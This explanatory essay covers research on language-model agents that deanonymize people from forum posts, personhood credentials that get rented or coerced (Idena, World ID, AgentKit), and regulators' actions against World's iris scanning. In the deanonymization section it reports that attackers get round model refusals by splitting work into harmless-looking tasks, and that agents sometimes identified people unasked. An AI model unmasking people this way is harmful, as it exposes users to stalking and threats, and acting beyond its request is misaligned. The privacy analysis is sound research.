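Deanonymization used to require a skilled investigator or structured data. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared lists of ratings, so it couldn't do much with ordinary conversation. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people from that kind of text.

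The researchers began with 338 people whose profiles on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised what each person's posts revealed, and software removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them (67 percent) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and otherwise almost always declined to guess. About 90 percent of the names it gave were therefore correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

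At $1 to $4 per account, trying to identify everyone on a dissidents' forum with 1,000 members would cost between $1,000 and $4,000. A former partner looking for one person would spend a few dollars.

The agent did less well on Reddit. The researchers removed the names of 25 academics whose usernames had contained their real names, and the agent identified 13 of them and got 5 wrong. Among 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs, it identified 9 and got one wrong. Many in this second group talked about software engineering in general terms and never mentioned an employer.

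The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted and then published. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers could not fully confirm the matches. Unlike the people in the other tests, these scientists had not chosen to reveal who they were.

A second set of experiments compared two collections of profiles directly. Software summarized each person's posts, looked for similar summaries in the other collection, compared the closest candidates in more detail, and reported a match only when its confidence was high enough. The team kept its code and data private to avoid helping anyone misuse the method.

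In the largest cross-site test, the software looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of its matches were right, it found 45.1 percent of the people. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent. The software's success rate fell fairly slowly as the pool grew. With the threshold set so that 90 percent of matches were right, it found 68 percent of the people in a pool of 1,000 and 55 percent in the full pool. The researchers extrapolate that it would find about 45 percent among a million candidates.

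Matching people by their film discussion on Reddit was much harder. The researchers studied 9,781 people who had posted both in r/movies and in smaller film communities, separated the two sets of posts and kept only their opinions of films. At 99 percent precision, the software correctly matched 2.8 percent of the pairs. Nearly half the people had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90 percent precision, the software matched 3.1 percent of that group and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

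In the last test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and kept comments on all subjects. The software matched about a third of the users at 99 percent precision. Someone who abandons an account and starts again under a new name is in a similar position, but might take more care the second time.

### Do the results carry over to people who are hiding?

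Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their subjects were easier to identify than most. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and may mention a city or an employer that a careful person would leave out. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. The models may also have been trained on Hacker News and Reddit, although their results improved when they reasoned for longer, which memorization alone wouldn't explain.

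The researchers expect to identify fewer people outside the experiment but argue that a cautious attacker would make no more wrong guesses there. Even if that is right, a larger share of the names would be wrong. If the agent made the same 25 mistakes among 338 users who were more careful, but identified only 34 correctly, 42 percent of the names it gave would be wrong, and innocent strangers might receive the threats.

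The same arithmetic that produces false alarms about bots applies here, because most accounts on one site have no counterpart in any given list of names. In the researchers' notation,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match to find, TPR is the share of those that the software matches correctly, and FMR is the share of those that it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match for which the software names somebody anyway. As π falls, wrong names for unmatched accounts come to far outnumber the correct ones.

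Lermen and colleagues report that their software could still find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. That precision requires giving a wrong name to no more than about one unmatched account in a million. They tested 5,000 unmatched accounts, so they must have seen no errors at that threshold. Seeing no errors in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true error rate of six in 10,000. At that rate, a search through ten million accounts would produce about 90 correct names and 6,000 wrong ones. The researchers do warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

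Attackers have an advantage over bot detectors, though. A platform that checks for bots has to decide about every account, while a blackmailer trying to match accounts to people can ignore thousands of doubtful matches and pursue the few that look certain. Someone who already suspects that a colleague is behind an account only has to test that one person.

### Identification from a single comment

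The agents in these experiments needed a web search or a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave models only a single text and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username for 69 percent of comments by Redditors who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. The comments were newer than the model's training data, so it must have recognised the writers from their earlier posts. It also identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews of scientific papers.

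The risk depends mainly on how much a person has written. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2 percent of texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar, and none of the Reddit users who had never posted in the community before. This is encouraging for someone who opens a throwaway account to ask one question in a bereavement group. But when the researchers let Fable 5.2 reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 8 to 38 percent on Redditors who were slightly familiar to it, so people with short histories may not stay safe for long.

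Reddit already shows a username beside every comment, so identifying that username does no harm by itself. The harm would come from recognising the same writer on a second account or another site. Desai and colleagues didn't test second accounts, where people may write differently.

Model refusals offer little protection. Lermen and colleagues point out that an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising and ranking, and Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused to name an author. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to a person when nobody had asked them to identify anyone. On the version of the Netflix data with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56.0 percent for a conventional method.

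One defence is to have a chatbot rewrite a comment before posting it. Desai and colleagues found that this helps only partly, and detectors flag most text that AI has rewritten. A person who disguises their style to escape a stalker may therefore be accused of being a bot, and might then have to give the platform more personal information to prove they are human.

### What a hidden profile protects

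Hiding a Reddit profile leaves its posts in their communities, and copies survive elsewhere. For *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) downloaded the complete histories of 3,389 bots from an archive of Reddit data on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data. Lermen and colleagues used Reddit data from the same service for their test of earlier and later comments. Deleting a post doesn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded or from models already trained on it.

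Hiding the page is worthwhile because it still stops casual readers, the largest group, and probably makes a system like the Zurich profiler harder to run on every poster in a thread. But a determined attacker with the archive loses access only to recent posts. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting bulk exports and detecting scrapers, which would make new copies harder to collect but would not affect existing ones.

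People who give up a second account because of the setting may also become easier for software to identify, since a model can then draw on one long history covering many subjects. Separate accounts protect people better, as long as they don't discuss the same things on both. In the film experiment, people became much easier to match as they wrote about more of the same subjects in two places.

Hiding posting histories harms bot detection less than it seems to, because readers are poor at spotting bots even when they can see the posts. Outside investigators and wary buyers do lose a way to check accounts for themselves. On balance, a public history has become weak evidence that an account is human, at least to the people who read it, and much stronger evidence of who that human is. Better text detection doesn't change this, because a platform can run a detector without showing anyone's history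 to strangers.

### A test of both at once

Nobody has tested the same accounts for both how well a posting history shows that the owner is human and how much it reveals about who they are. Researchers could recruit people who keep two separate accounts and are willing to disclose the link in confidence. These volunteers would be less secretive than the average person hiding their identity, but much closer to that person than people who advertise their LinkedIn pages are. The researchers could also add AI agents to the same communities, with the moderators' agreement and a general notice to members.

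Researchers could then show readers and detection software one comment from each account, followed by 10, 100 and the full history. At each stage they would record how many AI agents the readers and the software caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, and how many people the identification software named correctly and incorrectly. Most of the agents should have had a few months to build up a history, because an operator who wants to deceive a forum will take that time.

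The results would help a platform decide how much of a posting history to show. If comments beyond the latest 20 didn't help readers spot agents but did make users easier to identify, a profile could show those 20 and hide the rest. If people could catch many more agents with the full history, moderators would have a much stronger case for seeing it. Reddit could also publish the share of confirmed bots that had hidden profiles, alongside the share of ordinary users who hide theirs.

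## Do credentials stay with the people they were issued to?

Readers often guess wrong when they use a posting history to judge whether a person runs an account. A personhood credential would remove the need to guess, but only if the person the issuer checked is still the one using it. The cryptography cannot establish this, because a proof from someone's phone shows only that some person or program can use the secret stored there.

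Ana might have sold or rented out her credential. A relative, an employer or a campaign organiser might have pressed her to hand it over, or she might have let her AI agent use it. The site receives the same proof in every case, so it can't accept Ana's agent and reject a stranger who is paying her.

### Hired humans on Idena

The best evidence on this comes from Idena, a small cryptocurrency network that tried to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

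Every one to three weeks, all Idena members logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which made a sensible story. Because everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots did not pass the test in those years.

Accounts were also hard to sell. Idena locked up 20 percent of what each account earned, and withdrawing that money closed the account. The seller still knew the private key (the secret that controls an account) after a sale, so a buyer had to worry that the seller would immediately withdraw the locked money and close the account.

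Some operators paid people to take Idena's proof-of-personhood tests. In December 2020, an operator in Russia told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to do this for cash. Another in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some recruits used altered software that hid their private keys from them. An Egyptian operator's pool included children, and Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game.

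In the later period, an account earned only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every few weeks. But Ohlhaver and colleagues put median hourly income at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay local wages and keep most of the reward.

By May 2022, Idena's 31 largest pools all showed signs that someone other than the members held the keys to their accounts. For example, accounts in the same pool acted at the same time and sent their earnings to one address. Transfers between pools suggested that 23 operators ran all 31. Together, these operators controlled at least 40 percent of Idena's roughly 15,000 accounts, and three of them controlled 19 percent.

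Those figures are better evidence of who controlled the accounts than of exploitation. Some members may have knowingly handed over their keys to save themselves trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that many did, because they found no advertisements for such a service, no lawsuits and no complaints from members about unpaid money. That absence is weak evidence, although thousands of customers in several countries would normally produce a few disputes. Whether members consented matters little to a site that wants a different person to direct each account, because either way one operator ran hundreds of accounts that had all passed a humanness check.

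Idena paid people for being verified, but a forum doesn't, so an attacker would have to use their own money to hire its members. However, pools were easier to detect on Idena because its transactions were public. Ohlhaver and colleagues used those transactions to find the pools. With unlinkable credentials, nobody could see that one operator was using 1,400 of them across many sites.

### Reports of traded World IDs

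World, formerly Worldcoin, issues its World ID to people who let a device called an Orb scan their irises. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 press reports that sellers on Chinese sites offered credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for as much as $30. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* also mentions people there who signed up and then sold their World IDs.

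In April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged a "black market for verified accounts", according to Stocktwits' *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (2026). Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a screenshot he shared of accounts on sale for as little as $0.50. The screenshot doesn't show that the accounts worked or that anyone bought them, and neither report gives sales figures. The low price might mean that buyers expected the accounts to fail.

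In 2024 World introduced Face Auth, which compares a selfie with an image from the person's enrolment that stays on their phone. The Defiant's *Worldcoin pilots Face Auth account verification to prevent fraud* quotes the company as saying that this defends against someone who "steals (or purchases)" a phone to use its World ID. A thief would fail the check, but a holder who rents out a credential could still take the selfie whenever the customer asked.

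Ohlhaver and colleagues predict that operators will turn to hiring people once accounts become difficult to sell, as happened on Idena. They therefore regard a market in sold accounts as a sign that a system's protections are still weak. One network is thin support for a general rule, but operators elsewhere would have the same incentive.

### What a rented credential costs

If a credential rents for p and a site allows k accounts per credential, each account costs p/k. For example, renting a credential for $20 and opening five accounts with it costs $4 per account.

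Attackers already pay for accounts, so the question is how much $4 would add to what they pay. Most platforms ask new users for a code sent by text message, and suppliers with thousands of SIM cards sell those codes to anyone. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices of codes for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table compares them with three possible prices for credentials.

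| What the attacker buys | Per account | 30 accounts | 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code for X or Instagram | $0.10 | $3 | $10,000 |
| Code for a US number, average platform | $0.26 | $7.80 | $26,000 |
| Code for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $30.60 | $102,000 |
| Code for a Japanese number, average platform | $4.93 | $147.90 | $493,000 |
| Credential at $0.50, five accounts each | $0.10 | $3 | $10,000 |
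| Credential at $20, five accounts each | $4 | $120 | $400,000 |
| Credential at $20, one account each | $20 | $600 | $2,000,000 |

A verified account costs somewhat more than the price of a code, because not every code works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with codes from one large supplier and more than 90 percent of the time with codes from another.

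At $4 an account, bulk spam would mostly be unprofitable. A spammer who earns 50 cents from an account before moderators ban it profits if the account costs ten cents but loses $3.50 if it costs $4. An operator who wanted 100,000 accounts would also have to recruit 20,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. But a mattress company could buy thirty fake customer accounts for $120 and recover the money with its first sale. Someone determined to harass a former partner needs only one account, and would probably pay the full $20 for it.

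If a fraudster can resell a free trial for $10 and a credential costs between $10 and $50, buying the credential is profitable when it can be used for five trials but not when it can be used for only one. This is another reason to keep a strict limit on benefits, even where a forum allows each person several accounts.

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured well. If the fifty-cent offers for World accounts were real, using each credential for five accounts would bring the price down to ten cents per account, the same as a text-message code for Instagram.

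Two things would push p/k down further. The first is that a middleman could use one credential on many sites, because unlinkability stops a site from detecting that another has already admitted it. Suppliers already use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms and spread its cost among them, according to Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study. A middleman who used a $20 credential to open five accounts on each of ten sites would pay 40 cents an account. The second is that few holders would mind losing access to sites they had never meant to join, such as a home-repair forum.

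An attacker can also rent credentials wherever people are poorest. Verification codes are expensive in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. But a Facebook account registered in Russia, where a code costs 8 cents on average, can comment on an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the country of a phone number, so operators of fake accounts need local numbers. Code prices for the two platforms rose by an average of 15 and 12 percent respectively in the month before national elections. A site could accept only local credentials, which would raise the rent but also shrink the group within which an honest user is anonymous.

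### Credentials used under pressure

Raising the price of renting a credential doesn't protect people who hand theirs over because they are afraid to refuse. A husband can demand his wife's credential without paying for it, and a landlord, a local party organiser or a manager who wants staff to praise the company online may be able to do the same.

Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that financial firms adopting World ID will keep Orbs in their offices to sign up staff who have not yet had their irises scanned. Nusca reports no misuse of this by any firm, but an employee may find it hard to decline a scan at work, and she might later use the same credential in private.

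*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* lists coercion, theft and loss among the weaknesses of digital identity, and argues that personhood should give people rights to take part online that nobody can erode. A credential that a relative can demand does not meet that standard. The most practical protection is to let the holder go back to the issuer alone, cancel the old credential and get a new one. Ohlhaver and colleagues mention such replacement as a defence against coercion. It would also make buyers wary, since a seller could cancel the credential after selling it.

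Replacing a credential has drawbacks. The issuer has to keep a record that lets it recognise the woman asking for a new one, and a husband who checks the phone might notice the change. If he then demands the new credential, she is no better off.

### When the holder sends an agent

In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, a product that lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World calls such an agent a "human-backed agent". Snow (2026) criticized the product in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, writing that a company founded to protect people from bots was "helping bots borrow a person's humanity".

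A user links an agent such as Claude Code or Codex to the credential with an API key, a string of characters that lets software use a service. The agent can then prove to sites that a unique human is behind it, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*. If the proof works as World intends, a shop could limit a scarce product to one per verified person, no matter how many agents each person sent.

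World's proof that a user is human can mean very different things depending on the product. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reported that World packaged AgentKit with its app and its tool for Zoom calls as a product for banks in October 2026. The Zoom tool compares the enrolment record, a live selfie and the current video frame, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, so a badge on a call is fairly good evidence that an enrolled person is there. AgentKit's proof means that an enrolled person connected a program at some point and has not disconnected it.

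The second kind of mark would mislead most readers if it appeared on a forum post. A member of a bereavement group who sees "verified human" beside a kind reply will assume a human wrote it. PACT avoids this problem because its tokens do not certify that a person is present.

Delegation tools may also make rental easier. Without them, someone renting out a credential has to lend the phone or be available to answer its requests. If the service lets her authorise any agent, she can authorise the customer's agent. World could limit the number of agents per person or check whether one operator controls many agents, but it would need to keep more information about who had authorised which agents.

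### Marking what an agent did

Otsuka and colleagues describe a delegated identity as a permission that others can trace to a person or organisation with legal standing. The permission should narrow each time it is passed on. If Ana lets her agent spend $200 on boiler parts, and that agent asks a second agent to compare prices and order, the second may spend at most $200.

OAuth, the standard that lets one app act on a user's account in another without the password, works well when Ana authorizes a single agent, because a token can identify both of them. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a longer chain, in which that agent passes the task to another, so a shop dealing with the second agent may be unable to confirm that Ana agreed to anything. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has proposed tokens that mark an action as taken on someone's behalf,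 but Otsuka and colleagues argue that its method of asking the person for approval cannot keep up with agents that act continuously.

Companies are selling partial solutions. ForkLog reports that Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets developers require a verified human at any step of an agent's work, with a full record. The login company Okta plans a product called Human Principal, which would let services check whether there is a person behind an agent and set rules accordingly. GLEIF, a foundation concerned with the identity of organisations, asks a similar question about companies' agents, namely who may give an agent authority and how the other side can verify it.

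A forum could use a simpler scheme with two labels, one for posts an agent sent under a general permission and one for posts the holder approved individually. It could not honestly label a post "written by a person", because the holder may have approved or pasted in a chatbot's text.

Idena's history suggests that operators will accept such labels when labelling makes their work easier. In March 2021 the network let pools declare themselves, which saved operators from running separate software for every account but limited each declared pool to one vote. The convenience helped pools of more than 15 accounts grow from 22 percent of accounts in June 2021 to 61 percent in May 2022, when they held only 2.4 percent of votes. A site that gave labelled agents easier access would probably get more agents that are honestly labelled, but also more agents overall.

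The labels can expose people. If the chain of permissions behind Ana's agent ends in her legal name, every shop and forum along the way can see whose agent it is, and a record of every approval shows when she was awake and what she agreed to. If the chain ended instead in the nullifier that her phone computes for each site, a forum could hold her account responsible for the agent's posts without learning who she is.

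### The price of tighter binding

Sites that want to make sure they are dealing with the enrolled person rather than a delegate can ask for proof more often. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* quotes a description of the new World ID, which says it lets a site confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an interaction.

The checks need not send anyone's face to a company. Worldcoin (2024) said that Face Auth runs entirely on the user's device. But the user controls that device. World's white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, acknowledges no absolute assurance that the phone is running the right code or that the camera's input is genuine. A site could require device attestation, but that gives phone makers the gatekeeping power that Mozilla objects to. Or the company could collect the face images and compare them itself, which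 would create the record that checking on the device was meant to avoid.

Frequent checks would burden honest users more than they would burden an operator who rents credentials. A ten-second selfie every day adds up to about an hour a year. At the median incomes that Ohlhaver and colleagues use, the operator could buy that hour for $0.72 in Indonesia or $2.18 in Russia, though people would probably want more for the daily interruption. Every honest user would spend the same hour, and anyone whose face had changed through injury or surgery might fail the check.

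Idena required its users to take a test at a fixed hour every few weeks. No machine could pass the test at the time, but operators still came to control at least 40 percent of the accounts. Repeated checks do stop people who steal a credential or buy it outright. A forum that wants this protection could require a face check to open an account or vote in a poll, but not for ordinary posting. Someone could still force a credential's owner to take the check.

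## Iris scans for proof of personhood: World's record

World has tried to give everyone one anonymous credential by photographing their eyes. Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, develops the technology. A foundation in the Cayman Islands has been responsible for the personal data since July 2023, when the project launched its cryptocurrency under the name Worldcoin. BeInCrypto reports that millions of people have given World their biometric data. TechIntelPro's *World ID Scales Proof of Human Across Digital Platforms in AI Era* (2026) reports more than 450 million uses of World ID by April, but one person can use the credential many times.

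Regulators or courts on four continents have acted against the project, mostly over how it obtained people's consent. World has since redesigned parts of its system, so some of the findings concern practices it has dropped.

### What happens at the Orb

The most detailed outside account of enrolment comes from Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), which inspected two of the project's companies in September 2023. BayLDA describes the following steps for a new user such as Ana.

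1. Ana installs the World App, and her phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone.
2. She confirms that she is at least 18 and consents to the use of her biometric data. The app then shows a QR code, which she holds up to the Orb, a sphere about the size of a football.
3. The Orb photographs her face and eyes, partly in infrared light. Its software checks that a live person is standing there and that she isn't wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern.
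4. The Orb turns the photographs of her irises into an iris code, a string of 0s and 1s.
5. World's system compares the code with those of everyone who has already enrolled.
6. If it finds no match, World adds her public key to a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. That key is her World ID. World also pays her some of its cryptocurrency.

When a site later asks for proof, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its private key matches one of the keys on the ledger, without revealing which. The site uses a nullifier to check whether she has signed up there before.

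Software makes the iris code by passing a filter over the photograph and measuring the pattern around each point. Each measurement is a pair of numbers, like a position on a graph. The software records only which quarter of the graph the position falls in, written as 0s and 1s. World discards the rest because a finer measurement would change more with the angle of the camera.

Two scans of the same eye never give exactly the same code, so the system counts the positions at which two codes differ, a measure called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110100 and 10010101 differ at two of their eight positions. Codes from two people's eyes differ at roughly half their positions, as two rows of coin tosses would, so a distance well below half means the same person has been scanned before.

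World can't protect the codes by storing only their hashes, because two scans of Ana's eye would produce hashes as different as hashes from two strangers' eyes. Any system that recognises an eye it has scanned before has to store data that allows an approximate comparison.

Approximate comparison also causes mistakes, which become more common as more people enrol. If the codes of two different people matched once in a billion comparisons, the system would wrongly reject about one newcomer in a hundred with 10 million people enrolled, and nearly one in ten with 100 million. World's real error rate may be much lower. Its consent form in Hong Kong warned that the system might mistake a newcomer for someone already enrolled, and users had no way to report such an error, according to *Privacy Commissioner's Office Finds that the Operation of the Worldcoin Project* (2024) by the PCPD, the territory's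 privacy regulator. Eye disorders may also make iris recognition less accurate, as Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes.

### Where the iris codes go

For almost ten months after the launch, World kept complete iris codes in one central database. BayLDA told the company in December 2023 that its protections were inadequate, and later reprimanded it for storing the codes as plain text. World replied that a thief could not have tied a code to a person, because nobody else had the Orb's cameras or the secret algorithm that makes the codes. That defence weakens as World opens its system to inspection, and Tools for Humanity now advertises that much of the Orb is open source.

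In May 2024, World deleted the complete codes and replaced them with shares, pieces that look random on their own but together restore the code. Two parties that each hold a share of Ana's code can compare it with a newcomer's code without either party having Ana's complete code. A simplified example with a four-digit code shows how.

Ana's code, 1011, can be written as (+1, −1, +1, +1), with +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. One holder gets four random numbers, say (5, −3, 8, 2). The other gets the difference between Ana's code and those numbers, (−4, 2, −7, −1). A newcomer's code, 1001, becomes (+1, −1, −1, +1). Each holder multiplies its numbers by the newcomer's, position by position, and adds up the results. One gets 5 + 3 − 8 + 2 = 2, and the other gets −4 − 2 + 7 − 1 = 0, for a total of 2. Identical codes would give 4, and each differing position lowers the total by 2, so the codes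 differ at one position. Real systems use large numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that neither holder can learn anything about the code from its own numbers.

The first version had weaknesses. The two holders were Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and Worldcoin Europe, which the foundation owns, and both used Amazon's cloud. BayLDA pointed out that merging their databases would restore every code, although World's contracts penalized this. Each comparison also still required sending the newcomer's complete code to both companies.

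World replaced this arrangement in 2025. The Orb no longer has to submit a complete code, and the parties no longer see the distances between codes, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). The article names four outside participants: the software company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at Berkeley. Forrester, however, quotes the company as counting three. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of the computers. Users therefore no longer rely on two companies from the same project to keep their shares apart.

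At first, the Orb deleted the photographs it took unless the user agreed to send them to the company, which wanted them for research and product development. World told users that agreeing would save them a second visit if the algorithm changed. Since 2024, the images have gone to the user's phone. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) presents this as giving users control over any later use of their data. The change also made the Face Auth selfie check possible.

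### The company's privacy case

Tools for Humanity's main promise is that it keeps no personal data. Its *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) states that the Orb holds the photographs and iris code only for the seconds that enrolment takes, then sends a signed and encrypted copy to the user's phone. The policy concludes that "you alone have a copy of your personal data". In an interview, *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026), the company's policy chief, Nick Pickles, argued that a service should collect only the data it needs to answer its question.

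World's design follows that principle in what it reveals to sites, which learn far less than they would from a passport. But the promise about having the only copy depends on whether the shares still count as personal data. World argued to BayLDA that neither the codes nor the shares were personal data, because nothing linked them to a World ID, a name or any other identifier. It also argued that the codes were not biometric data in the legal sense, because it used them only to check that each person was unique, never to identify them. BayLDA nonetheless ordered World to erase the codes and the shares.

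The authority's description of the system also shows where users had to trust the company. At enrolment, World's servers received Ana's iris code and public key together, so her anonymity depended partly on nobody keeping a record linking the two. The company also received her IP address whenever she used World ID. The Orb signals when it recognises a returning eye, so anyone who could make Ana stand in front of one could find out whether she had enrolled, but not which sites she used.

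### What regulators decided

| Date | Authority | Main grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Spain | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and difficulty withdrawing consent | Temporary ban |
| March 2024 | Portugal | Similar complaints, including scans of minors | Temporary ban |
| May 2024 | Hong Kong | Unnecessary and excessive collection; unfair collection | Order to stop scanning |
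| December 2024 | Bavaria, for the EU | No valid consent to storage; no right to erasure; insecure storage | Orders to erase data and obtain explicit consent; World appealed |
| January 2025 | Brazil | Payment could compromise free consent | Ban on paying for scans |
| May 2025 | Indonesia | Doubts about local operators' registration | Suspension |
| May 2025 | Kenya's High Court | No adequate impact assessment; consent by inducement | Order to delete data |
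| October 2025 | Colombia | Breaches of data-protection law | Permanent closure |
| October 2025 | Philippines | Payment was "undue influence" | Order to stop |

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, made ten undercover visits to six scanning sites, then returned with warrants in January 2024. It found that World had scanned 8,302 people there. The privacy notice and consent form were not available in Chinese, and staff neither explained them nor checked anyone's age. World could also keep face and iris images for up to ten years to train its AI models, which the regulator considered far too long.

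The PCPD also ruled that the face and iris images were unnecessary because staff could see that a participant was human. That objection applies to a test of humanness but not to a test of uniqueness, since an operator in Central can't tell by looking at Ana whether she enrolled in Causeway Bay last week. The PCPD's objections to the missing translations and ten-year retention are stronger, because World could have corrected both without giving up its uniqueness check.

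BayLDA, which led the European case because World's only establishment in the European Economic Area was in Bavaria, addressed uniqueness more directly. World had asked users for consent to compare their code with those already stored, but not to keep it and compare it with the codes of later users. For the second step it relied on "legitimate interest", a ground that lets European organisations process data without consent when their reasons outweigh the effect on the person. BayLDA ordered World to get explicit consent for this step too, and to let users erase their codes and shares.

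World argued that having to rely on consent to store iris codes would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system, and that letting users erase their codes had already been costly. If Ana withdrew her consent and World deleted her code, the Orb would no longer recognise her, so she could enrol again and return to a forum that had banned her. World had offered erasure for about five weeks in spring 2024, but stopped when it split the codes into shares, arguing that the shares were not personal data.

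The objection has some merit but seems overstated. If World cancelled the old credential whenever it erased a code, a person would still have only one valid World ID at a time. She could open new accounts with the new ID, but an operator who wanted many of them would have to keep sending people back to an Orb, which is slower than buying World IDs from people who already have them. Erasure would also let Ana escape the former partner who had found her account. The risk is greater for a site that hands out cash, because someone could collect the payment twice.

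The deadlines in the European orders also do not start until the decision becomes final, and BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024) recorded that the company intended to appeal. World would then have a week to erase the codes and shares it had collected through its European subsidiary, a month to offer erasure and two months to obtain valid consent. If it ignored every order, the penalty payments would total €440,000, although BayLDA could impose fines as well.

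World responded publicly that the ruling concerned outdated practices, BeInCrypto reported. That is a fair reply on security, because World had already deleted the plain-text codes and has since brought in outside parties. It doesn't address consent or erasure. Splitting a code makes it harder to steal, but World still uses Ana's eye to block her from enrolling a second time, even if she no longer wants to be in the system.

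### Paying people to enrol

*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) describes the early project as a cryptocurrency that World gave to anyone willing to have their eyes scanned. Many people enrolled mainly for the payment, so regulators repeatedly questioned whether these people had freely agreed.

The Kenyan case offers the most detail. According to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the country's data protection commissioner learned in March 2022 that the companies were collecting sensitive data without registering. In June, the commissioner told them to restrict it. In September, their lawyers replied that the companies would continue. The government suspended the project in August 2023, after the project had launched its token.

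Five civil society organisations then sued. They valued each person's tokens at about 7,000 shillings, or $50. World's lawyers answered that participation was voluntary and informed and that the companies had submitted an impact assessment, which sets out the risks of an organisation's data collection and its plans to reduce them. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected both claims and accused the project of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens".

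The judge argued, mostly from general reasoning, that a reward could be irresistible to vulnerable people. She cited no survey of what users understood or would have done without it. Her finding about the local operators is stronger evidence that consent was lacking. Companies such as Platinum De Plus often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf, and people who never saw the terms can't have agreed to them, whether or not they were paid.

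Medical researchers pay volunteers without making their consent worthless, but an ethics committee reviews those payments, and the researchers have to explain the risks first. World's users in Nairobi and Hong Kong had neither protection, which made the money a much larger part of their decision. A defender of World's payments could still say that $50 is real help, and that most technology companies take people's data and pay them nothing.

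Reporters had found similar problems before the launch. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in six countries for an investigation published in *MIT Technology Review* in April 2022. They reported that World's representatives used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. Interviews can't show how common such treatment was, but officials in Kenya and Hong Kong independently found much the same conduct.

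Human rights groups objected to who was scanned as well as how. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) called the collection predatory and said it had targeted vulnerable communities with promises of financial inclusion. Nora Mbagathi, who directs the Katiba Institute, one of the organisations that sued, said that Africans in particular are treated as an "extractable data source". People who kept the tokens they were paid may not have gained much, since Torpey reports that by October 2026 the token was worth about 95 percent less than at its peak.

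Payment also undermines the credential, because people who enrol only for the money lose little by selling their World ID afterwards. A project that wants holders to guard their credentials would do better to recruit people who need a World ID.

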